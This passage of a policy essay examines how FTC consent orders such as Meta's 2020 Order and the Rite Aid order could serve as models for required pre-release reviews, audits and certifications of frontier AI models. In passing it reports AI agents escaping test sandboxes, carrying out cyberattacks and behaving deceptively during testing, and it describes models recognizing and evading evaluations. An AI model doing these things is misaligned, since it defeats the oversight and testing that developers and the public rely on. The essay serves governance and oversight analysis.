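Making a company delete a model takes away what the company gained from misusing data, which is useful when the FTC cannot fine it. But the remedy has little to do with safety testing. A model that was trained lawfully but released without enough tests is not the product of misused data. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that define it, deleting the developer's copy would not remove the copies other people have.

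### The Rite Aid order

The FTC's December 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is closer to a release review. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The software compared shoppers with a database of images of tens of thousands of people, many of them poor images from security cameras and employees' phones. When it found a supposed match, it alerted employees, who might follow the customer, order them to leave or call the police.

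The software was often wrong. In one five-day period, it sent more than 900 alerts to over 130 stores, from New York to Seattle, each matching a person to the same image. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. The FTC alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in largely Black and Asian neighborhoods.

According to the FTC, Rite Aid did not test the software's accuracy before using it, even though one supplier's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy, and did not track the rate of false alerts afterwards. The FTC charged this as an unfair practice, so it did not have to show that Rite Aid had broken a promise. Rite Aid said it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations, and that it had tried the technology in a limited number of stores and stopped more than three years earlier. Rite Aid was in bankruptcy and paid no penalty.

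The order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores and online for five years. It also had to delete the images it had collected and any models built from them. For other automated biometric surveillance, and for facial recognition after the ban, the order set these conditions:

1. Before using a system, Rite Aid must assess in writing how its errors could injure customers, including through severe emotional distress.
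2. The assessment must consider whether accuracy tests used reliable methods and conditions similar to those in stores, and whether errors affect some groups more than others.
3. Rite Aid must adopt safeguards against the risks it finds, and train the employees who operate the system.
4. During use, it must repeat the assessment at least once a year and monitor how often the system is wrong.
5. It must stop using a system if it cannot control the risks.

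The fifth condition is stricter than anything in Meta's launch reviews because it would require Rite Aid to withdraw the system, whereas Meta may overrule its reviewers. The order also covers harms well beyond privacy, such as false accusations of theft.

However, Rite Aid itself would decide whether it had controlled the risks. The order requires outside assessments of its data security, but not of its surveillance systems. Nobody will learn how well the conditions work at Rite Aid, because the company closed its last stores in 2025. These conditions would also be harder to apply to a general-purpose AI model. A tester can calculate an error rate for face matching because each match is either right or wrong, but a model that writes code, gives medical advice and operates a computer has no single error rate, and its most dangerous uses may be ones that nobody thought to test.

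### The change of policy and the Rytr order

Rytr sold an AI writing service that could generate customer reviews from a few words, often with invented details about the product. In September 2024, the FTC alleged that the review tool gave subscribers the means to deceive consumers, and Rytr agreed to stop offering it. The vote was 3–2, and Ferguson, then a commissioner, argued in dissent that an AI tool is not illegal merely because somebody might use it for fraud.

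The Rytr order, which was to last 20 years, became final in December 2024, a month before the change of administration. In July 2025, the White House told the FTC in its AI Action Plan to review past orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel those that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC, with Ferguson as chairman, reopened the Rytr order in December 2025 and set it aside, finding that the original complaint had not met the legal requirements.

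The FTC also kept bringing cases over false claims. In April 2025, it announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing had found it to be 53% accurate. The settlement requires Workado to have reliable evidence for such claims.

In the FTC's view, Workado had deceived people about its own product, whereas any deception involving Rytr would have come from its subscribers. This distinction matters for AI safety because many of the most serious risks come from misuse, such as a criminal using a model to attack a hospital's computers. If the FTC applies its reasoning on Rytr consistently, it will need more than the possibility of misuse to act against the model's developer. It would have a much easier case if the developer had falsely claimed that the model refuses to help hackers.

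### The investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others

The FTC opened its current investigation in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on September 30, according to CBS News (*FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). Anthropic and OpenAI had each reported that AI agents had escaped from testing environments and carried out cyberattacks. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) called the investigation the first major US regulatory action since those reports.

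On October 14, the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. The demands cover documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The request for marketing materials suggests the FTC is considering a deception case, since staff could compare what the companies told customers with what their safety teams knew.

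On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An agency spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had also received such demands, but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC plans to send demands to other organizations as well.

OpenAI said that safety "remains a top priority" and that it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Early reports carried no statement from Anthropic. Curi reported that the company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, has since said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. By early December, the FTC had not announced a complaint or settlement in the investigation.

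A review just before release would have come too late to prevent several of the incidents behind the investigation, in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively during testing. To prevent such incidents, a developer would need to check a model before deploying it internally or connecting it to the internet for a test.

### From a safety promise to an order

Suppose a developer sells Courier, an invented AI agent that reads users' email and shops for them. Its website says that the developer tests every new version to make sure it obeys users' spending limits. In fact, the developer released the latest version before finishing those tests. The FTC could get from this lapse to a required release review in five steps:

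1. FTC staff demand the test records and question the engineers under oath. They establish that the tests were unfinished on the day of release.
2. The staff compare the records with the website. The statement was false, reasonable customers would have believed it, and the FTC presumes that safety claims are material. This is enough for deception, even if Courier never overspent.
3. If the website had promised nothing, the staff could try to prove unfairness. Suppose Courier ignored the limits and spent $40 without permission for each of 100,000 users. The $4 million loss is substantial, and users who had set a limit could not reasonably have avoided it. The FTC would also have to show that Courier's benefits did not outweigh the injury.
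4. The developer agrees to settle, and the Commission issues a consent order.
5. As fencing-in relief, the order requires a documented review before the release of any new version of Courier or a similar agent.

The third step is harder than the second, but it also applies to developers that avoid making promises. The Rite Aid case was a precedent for it, because the FTC treated the failure to test an AI system as part of an unfair practice. However, the case settled, so no court ruled on that theory.

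The fifth step also depends on the facts of the case. A review of how agents spend users' money is closely related to Courier's failure. The FTC would find it much harder to justify requiring tests of whether the developer's models could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer might still accept such tests in a settlement to avoid years of litigation.

This process is slow compared with AI development. Facebook's new launch reviews began about 31 months after the FTC reopened its investigation of the company. At the same pace, an investigation opened in July 2026 would lead to the first required reviews in February 2029. Developers would have replaced the models under investigation several times by then.

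States can act without waiting for the FTC. Stanciuc reported that eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, the day the FTC sent its demands. They allege that the company misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. New Mexico's case against Facebook showed that a state consumer protection law can bring a large penalty for false statements even when the company has not violated an earlier order.

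### Safety frameworks as promises

Several AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they intend to adopt before releasing a model with those abilities. Some of these statements are specific enough for investigators to check, though one like "Safety remains a top priority" is too vague. If a developer says it will not release a model before completing a certain test, investigators can compare the date the test was completed with the release date.

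Even a specific statement may be hard to enforce if the developer has reserved the right to change it. In its April 2025 framework, for example, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI announced such a change before a release, the FTC could hardly call the release deceptive. The FTC would have a better case if OpenAI secretly relaxed the requirements while still advertising them.

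The FTC must also show that the statement mattered to consumers. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published a safety report weeks later. Sixty British lawmakers accused the company of breaking a commitment it had made at an AI summit in Seoul, and Google denied the accusation. Few people choose a chatbot based on when its safety report was published, so the delay would make a weak deception case. The FTC would have a stronger case if a product page falsely claimed that outside experts had tested the model.

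If the FTC enforces such promises strictly, developers will have a reason to make fewer of them or word them more vaguely. Competition might limit this effect, because business customers often want detailed assurances before they give an AI agent access to their systems. But without a law requiring developers to publish their safety practices, the most careful developer could face more legal risk from its statements than one that publishes nothing.

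### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls," hire an "independent external auditor" to check whether they work, and set up a board committee to consider the auditor's reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). They also agreed to give their oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

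Zuckerberg drafted the accord, according to reports summarized in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Its structure closely resembles that of the 2020 Order, which binds his company. The reported terms do not mention the parts of that order that give the government some control: a review of each launch, a certification by the chief executive and a right for the FTC to reject the auditor.

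Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it sets no penalties or timeline. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the other executives agreed to it. Duball noted that when Trump listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. The FTC confirmed its investigation the next day.

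The accord is not legally enforceable by itself, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* reports. But the FTC has enforced voluntary commitments indirectly, by charging Google with falsely claiming to follow the Safe Harbor principles and an advertising industry code. The FTC could use the same theory against a company that told customers an independent auditor had checked its models under the accord when it had never hired one.

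A case based on the signature alone would be much harder to bring. The companies made their commitments to the president, and many consumers may never have heard of those commitments. Without a deadline, a company that has not hired an auditor can say that it still intends to. "Robust" also has no agreed meaning for AI controls, so the FTC would probably struggle to prove that a company's controls fell short unless they barely existed. The signatories said in the accord that putting the steps into law might eventually make sense, which would solve the enforcement problem if Congress also defined the terms.

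### Limits of the FTC's authority

The FTC can regulate for-profit AI companies, but its consumer protection work does not extend easily to everything they do. If a developer uses a model only internally, there are no customers for the developer to deceive about it. If the model hacks a website, the site's operators or users may be injured, but an attempt that the developer blocks injures nobody. The FTC has some authority over foreign companies whose conduct harms Americans, but it would struggle to inspect the release process of a laboratory in Beijing.

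Courts may also reject an order that is too vague. In 2018, a federal appeals court struck down an order requiring LabMD, a medical testing company, to have a "reasonable" data security program, because the order did not specify what LabMD had to do. A contested order to perform "adequate" safety tests on AI models could fail for the same reason. The FTC would need to specify the tests, which would require considerable technical knowledge.

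The FTC has few people for this work. Ferguson told Congress in May 2025 that he planned to reduce the agency to about 1,100 employees, who would handle antitrust as well as consumer protection. By its own count, Meta has more than twice as many people working on privacy alone. The FTC could rely on outside assessors, as it does with Meta, but it would still need its own experts to recognize a poor assessment.

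The president's control over the agency is another weakness. In February 2025, Trump ordered independent agencies to submit significant regulations for White House review and to follow his and the attorney general's interpretations of the law. A month later, he fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. Ferguson now also co-chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which has told AI companies to report and fix incidents immediately.

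Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi thought the demands for testimony appeared to confirm this, since Anthropic was the only company the FTC had named as receiving them. That is weak evidence of bias, because people at other companies also received demands and Anthropic had reported serious incidents of its own. But a developer negotiating over a release review would have reason to worry that the FTC might be more lenient with a politically favored competitor. The developer might also hope that a later administration would cancel the order, as happened with Rytr.

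The FTC Act fits catastrophic risks especially poorly because a practice is unfair only if it is at least "likely" to cause injury. In the LabMD case, the FTC argued that a small chance of a very large injury could be enough. When the appeals court suspended the order during the appeal in 2016, it doubted that "likely" could describe something with a low likelihood. If a model had a one in 10,000 chance of contributing to an attack that killed a million people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths. Most regulators would consider that intolerable, but on the court's reading the release might not be unfair.

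A deception claim avoids this problem because the FTC does not have to prove that injury is likely. It could act if the developer had falsely told customers that the model had passed tests for such dangers. If the developer had been honest about the risk and released the model anyway, the FTC would have to rely on unfairness. National security agencies would also worry that a foreign government could steal the model, which has little to do with what the developer told its customers.

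## How a required release review for AI models could be written

Many of the 2020 Order's terms could go into an AI rule almost unchanged, because they determine who reviews a launch and what the reviewers must write down. The definitions and deadlines would need much more work, because the FTC wrote them for social network features, and an engineer can usually predict what such a feature will do with users' information.

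### How model risks differ from privacy risks

Yearbook, the invented photo tool, computes face templates only because engineers wrote code for it, so a reviewer can learn what it does by reading its design. An AI model acquires its abilities during training, and its developer has to discover them by testing. Tests can miss abilities that appear once users write better instructions or connect the model to other software. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, treats a single round of test results as only a lower bound on a model's abilities.

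A model that passes every test can still fail after release. Suppose the developer of Courier, the invented shopping agent, runs a new version through 1,000 simulated purchases and it never exceeds a spending limit. After n trials without a failure, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n, so Courier might still fail in up to 0.3% of purchases. If users make 10 million purchases a day, up to 30,000 of them could fail. To show with the same confidence that Courier fails less than once in 10,000 purchases, the developer would need about 30,000 simulated purchases without a failure.

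This calculation assumes that Courier behaves the same in a simulation as in a real shop, which may be false if the model recognizes the test. OpenAI sorts models into tiers by the risk that people will lose control of them. In the lowest tier, a model can recognize a test if somebody prompts it to, and in the next tier, it can reliably evade detection by various evaluation methods. An ordinary product behaves differently under test only if somebody designs it to, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars that cut their emissions during official tests.

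Facebook could switch off Yearbook within minutes, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies or add a safeguard to them later.

Models can also do damage before release. OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It also gave early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached "Critical," the highest level on OpenAI's scale of cyberattack capability.

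### Events that would trigger a review

The 2020 Order requires a review before Facebook implements any new or modified product, service or practice. An AI rule should also require review before implementation, and it should keep the word "practice," which covers uses that customers never see. It would have to drop the order's restriction to users' information. It should also list the events that require a full review, because developers could otherwise dispute when a model has become a different one.

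| Event | Example | When the review must be complete |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The developer trains a successor to the model behind Courier | Before internal deployment, and again before release |
| Major update | Further training makes Courier much better at writing code | Before users get the update |
| New tools | Courier gains access to users' bank accounts | Before the tools go live |
| Internal deployment | Employees use the model to write the company's own software | Before employees get access, or before any test with internet access |
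| Release of weights | Anyone can download the model and run it | Before publication |

The largest addition is coverage of internal deployment. OpenAI applies its *Frontier Governance Framework* to internal use only "in some cases," where a model might circumvent oversight. The company's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, goes further and requires safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level, even one it does not intend to release. A rule should also cover tests with internet access, since a model can escape from a test before any employee has used it for work.

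Reviewers of a model with published weights should assume that other people will remove its safeguards. If Courier refuses to write malicious software only because of its safety training, the developer should test a version retrained to stop refusing, because criminals could make one.

Developers also make many small changes, such as rewording a model's standing instructions. A duty to review everything can quickly create a lot of routine work, as it did at Meta, which had 1,400 reviews a month and then automated the routine work. A short record should be enough for a minor change, as long as the developer must state why the change is minor.

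The 2020 Order never defines a "material" risk, but an AI rule could set numerical thresholds. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risk. Regulators can check these figures fairly easily, but they could not learn from them that Courier had gained access to bank accounts. A rule should therefore also require a full review when a test score crosses a set level or the model gets a powerful new tool.

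An exception for a model that is about to be replaced should expire if the new model is not released on time. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the risk report for its most capable models, and it considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This saves work, but the old model may stay in use, and the new one may be delayed.

### What the written review would contain

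All five items in a Privacy Review Statement have a useful equivalent for AI:

| Privacy Review Statement | AI release review |
|---|---|
| Types of information, and how Facebook will use, keep and share them | What the model can do, what tools it has and who will get access |
| Notice to users and their consent | What the developer tells customers and the government about the risks |
| Risks to privacy, confidentiality and integrity | Severe risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and harm to customers |
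| Existing and new safeguards | Safeguards, and how they performed when experts tried to defeat them |
| Known safeguards that Facebook rejected, with reasons | Safer options that the developer rejected, such as fewer tools or a later release |

Consent is much less useful in an AI release review than in a privacy review. A Courier user can agree to let the agent read their email, but the review also has to consider people who never agreed to anything, such as those at a hospital attacked by somebody else's AI agent.

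Chopra complained that the 2020 Order set no benchmark for an effective privacy program. AI developers have begun to write benchmarks for dangerous abilities. A model reaches OpenAI's second tier for cyberattacks, for example, if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the third if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. An Assessor could compare test results with these descriptions. But OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation, and most of its tiers for loss of control, as exploratory.

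OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If Courier made $4 million of unauthorized purchases, the loss would be 1/250 of the dollar threshold and would not count. A review limited to catastrophes would miss the kind of harm that consumer protection law deals with most often, so the rule should cover smaller losses too.

To make the review more honest, the developer should also describe the limits of its evidence, including how long it tested the model, whether it tested the exact version it is releasing and whether the model showed signs of recognizing the tests. It should say when its conclusion would no longer hold, as OpenAI already does when it justifies accepting a risk. If the review of Courier assumed the agent had no access to bank accounts, adding that access would automatically require a new review.

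These items would bring the review close to a safety case, which is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an aspiration and expressed doubt that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. If a law required that rigor immediately, developers would produce documents that only looked rigorous.

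### Who could stop a release

A launch review under the 2020 Order may end in a recommendation that managers ignore. OpenAI's process has the same structure. Its Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI has committed not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but its own leaders decide what is acceptable.

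A stronger clause would make a rejection binding unless the board committee overruled it and sent its written reasons to the regulator before release. The clause should also include a condition like the one in the Rite Aid order, which required the company to stop using a system whose risks it could not control. For Courier, that would mean turning off purchases if real users' spending limits failed more often than the reviewers had predicted.

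The rule also has to assign the burden of proof. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare an AI audit to a statistical test whose starting assumption works like a legal presumption. If the law presumes that Courier is safe, the developer can release it after 1,000 clean purchases because nobody has shown a problem. If the law presumes that Courier fails more than once in 10,000 purchases, the developer needs about 30,000 clean purchases before release. It would make sense to presume danger for published weights, which nobody can recall, and to be more lenient with a service the developer can switch off.

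A short waiting period would give outsiders time to object. As in merger law, the developer could file its review 30 days before release, then go ahead unless the government persuaded a court to stop it. This would delay only that model, whereas the FTC's 2023 proposal would have stopped all of Meta's launches. Urgent security fixes should be exempt.

Control has to continue after release, and the 2020 Order's rules for outside apps are a useful example. Each app developer must certify every year its purpose for using each type of information. When Facebook punishes an app, it may consider only the violation, the developer's record and the law. An AI rule could require similar declarations from customers who use a model's most dangerous abilities. It could also bar the AI developer from overlooking misuse because a customer spends a lot of money.

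### The outside Assessor

An AI law should keep in full the ban on relying primarily on management's assertions and the duty to disclose all material facts to the Assessor. Cen and Alur distinguish an external auditor, whom the company hires, from a third-party auditor, whom it does not. Facebook's Assessor is external, and being hired by the company it reviews gives it a conflict of interest. An AI law could let the regulator choose the Assessor and make the developer pay. It could also limit how long one firm serves, as the European Union's Digital Services Act does with its maximum of ten consecutive years.

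The Assessor must be able to use the model as well as read about it. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, meaning they can ask a system their own questions and see its answers. The Assessor of Courier could then try to make it overspend. But black-box tests cannot show what the developers intended or whether they follow good practice, so the Assessor would also need test records, interviews and evidence from internal deployment.

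Anthropic lets evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, as its chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). These "embedded evaluators" can observe decisions as the company makes them. But they may grow sympathetic to the people they work beside, so a rule should require rotating them.

What outsiders may publish is a separate problem. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had extensive access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact nonpublic information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on redacted material.

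Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This is a better reason than Meta had for hiding how many interviews its Assessor conducted, because publishing a training method could make dangerous models easier to build. The 2020 Order offers a workable compromise, since it bars the Assessor from withholding documents from the FTC as confidential. Under an equivalent clause for AI, the regulator would see everything, and the public would get a summary with a disclosure like METR's of what was missing.

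### The board committee and the certification

An AI developer would benefit from a board committee of independent directors, especially if its members could meet the Assessor without managers present. Quarterly meetings would be too infrequent, so the committee should meet before any release that reviewers have opposed or that would make a model's weights public. At least one member should understand AI evaluation, whereas Facebook's directors only have to understand compliance programs and privacy policies.

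The chief executive's certification should accompany each major release. It should cover facts that can be checked:

- the developer completed every required test on the version it is releasing, with the date of each test;
- the written review includes every result that the safety staff considered serious;
- the developer has met each condition that the reviewers set.

A statement that the model is "safe" would be worse, because nobody can verify it and a careful executive could not honestly sign it. The AI requirement should also omit the order's list of sources on which Zuckerberg may "solely" rely. An AI executive should have to read the Assessor's findings and any written objection from the reviewers, which would make ignorance a much weaker defense.

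### Deadlines and the pace of AI

If Facebook's deadlines applied to a model released on October 1, the chief executive's certification for the quarter ending December 31 would be due by February 14, 136 days after the release. AI would have changed considerably by then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that models' time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time.

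| Duty in the 2020 Order | Longest interval | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report, once Facebook has verified the incident | 30 days | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| Certification, for a release on October 1 | 136 days | 1.2 | 2.4 times |
| Test of safeguards | 12 months | 3.3 | 10 times |
| Assessment period | 24 months | 6.7 | About 100 times |

If the best models could complete one-hour tasks at the start of an Assessment period, they could complete 100-hour tasks by the end. The Assessor then has 60 days to finish the report, much of which would describe how the company had tested models it no longer sold.

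These figures measure progress mainly on software tasks. A model with twice the time horizon is not necessarily twice as dangerous, and the trend may not last. The October model becomes more capable only if the developer retrains it or gives it new tools. But the tests the developer used in October may be too easy for the model it wants to release in February.

An AI rule should therefore require the written review and the certification before release, and require the Assessor to report at least quarterly. Developers should repeat their tests of safeguards at every trigger. The official list of required tests should be updated regularly, because the time horizon could triple between updates even if they were only six months apart.

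The usual 20-year term creates the same problem on a larger scale, because it would span about 67 doublings at this pace. The 2020 Order lets Facebook request changes to the consent and deletion rules when technology changes, but it has no such provision for launch reviews. An AI order should schedule revisions and specify who may make them, to avoid a dispute like the one between Meta and the FTC.

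### Voluntary reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a review before each move to the next stage. This covers internal use better than the 2020 Order would. The commitment to outside checks is weaker, because OpenAI promises only that it "may" seek input from external experts.

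The review has stopped at least one release. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar," according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. There is no public example of Meta's launch reviews stopping a named product. But OpenAI set the bar itself, and it had good reason to appear careful while the FTC was investigating it.

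*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has let in embedded evaluators and paused model launches. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). At the pace in the table above, six weeks is about 0.4 doublings. The company will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models.

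Both companies therefore do things that the 2020 Order never required of Facebook, but unlike Facebook under the order, they can stop. Amodei hopes to formalize Anthropic's measures over time, but until then a new chief executive could drop them without breaking a promise to any regulator. In Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critic of the leading developers calls even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate" and doubts that it justifies racing to build more capable models.

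### What the law already requires

Three laws regulate the most capable models directly, though one of them is not yet in force:

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Duty around release | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Publish a report on the model by the day of release | No direct power; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
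| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Similar to California's | No direct power; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks | The European Commission can demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

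SB 53 is closest to the FTC's approach because it makes developers keep their own promises. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them for not following it. OpenAI's framework under this law is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, so California could seek a fine if the company released a model despite finding its risks unacceptable. Unlike the FTC in a deception case, the state would not have to show that the promise was likely to affect customers' choices. However, OpenAI can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

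The law also requires large developers to send California's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These deadlines suit AI much better than the 30 days in the 2020 Order. However, the maximum fine is $1 million, which would hardly deter a company that expects to earn billions from a model.

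New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned releases posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state later removed the ban and brought the law much closer to California's. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, who will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The European Union has the strongest powers. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to send the EU's AI Office a report, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The code also calls for independent outside evaluation, with exceptions such as models similar to ones already shown to be safe. Meta declined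 to sign the code in 2025, so it must show another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

None of the three laws makes a developer wait for a regulator's approval. The Commission can recall a model, but it would usually do so after release, when a recall would do little about weights that people have already downloaded.

### Proposals for audits and signed statements

California nearly adopted rules much closer to the 2020 Order. SB 1047, which its legislature passed in 2024, would have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and have a senior officer sign an annual statement of compliance. Lawmakers removed the threat of perjury charges for false statements after the industry objected. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that Congress should regulate these risks. Governor Gavin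 Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered the largest models regardless of their use, while smaller, more specialized models might be just as dangerous.

Two proposals in Congress, neither of which passed, would have involved federal agencies before AI systems were released. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have made companies assess automated systems used for critical decisions and send the FTC a summary before deployment, according to Cen and Alur. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before deploying a system.

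Amodei now proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. He also argues that compliance should not protect a developer from lawsuits over harm it negligently causes. This would keep a favorable report from becoming a defense, a danger Gray identified in privacy assessments. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on liability and on letting states pass stricter laws.

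*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. An obvious reason for suspicion is that a company that already pays for evaluators and audits would benefit if its rivals had to pay for them too. This interest does not make the proposals wrong, but it is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the details.

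### One developer or all of them

A consent order with a single developer can be precise. If Courier's developer had released it before finishing the tests of its spending limits, the FTC could name those tests in the order without action by Congress. The 2020 Order is so detailed because the government knew what Facebook had done wrong.

The disadvantage is that only one competitor has to slow down. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the developer of Courier were three months ahead of its closest rival, a 30-day wait would use up a third of its lead on every release. The FTC might also impose the order on the developer that had reported its incidents most openly, which would encourage the others to report less.

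OpenAI made a similar argument when it called for shared limits on how capable models may become before their developers demonstrate adequate safeguards. A company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal does not yet specify the limits or how a developer would pass the safety check. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier discussed a joint voluntary pause, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought competitors might struggle to agree to one. A law would remove the need for an agreement, and if it made every developer wait 30 days, they would release their models in the same order as before.

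Users would still get each model a month later, including people who would use it to repair security flaws or treat patients. The regulator could reduce the harm from this delay by letting selected security teams use the model during the waiting period. A rule that covered every developer would also burden small companies more than large ones, because a safety case takes much the same work whatever the company's revenue. California reserves its strictest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. That spares small firms paperwork, but they can also publish the weights of a dangerous model, so a rule about weights should depend on what the model can do.

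Foreign competition limits how long any wait can be. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. A 30-day wait would use up a twelfth to a sixth of that lead if Chinese developers did not have to wait. An American law could apply to Chinese companies that sell access to their models in the United States, but it could not stop them from publishing weights elsewhere.

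A general law could be combined with individual orders. The law would set the triggers, contents and waiting period of the review for every developer. A developer that violated the law could then receive an order requiring more frequent Assessments or outside approval. This would reserve the heaviest requirements for developers that had broken the law, while still regulating the rest before they caused harm.

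Whether Congress will pass such a law is uncertain. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have called for legislation, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. California could act sooner by modestly amending SB 53, which already requires a public report by the day of release. Making the report due 30 days earlier would give outsiders time to read it before anyone could use the model.
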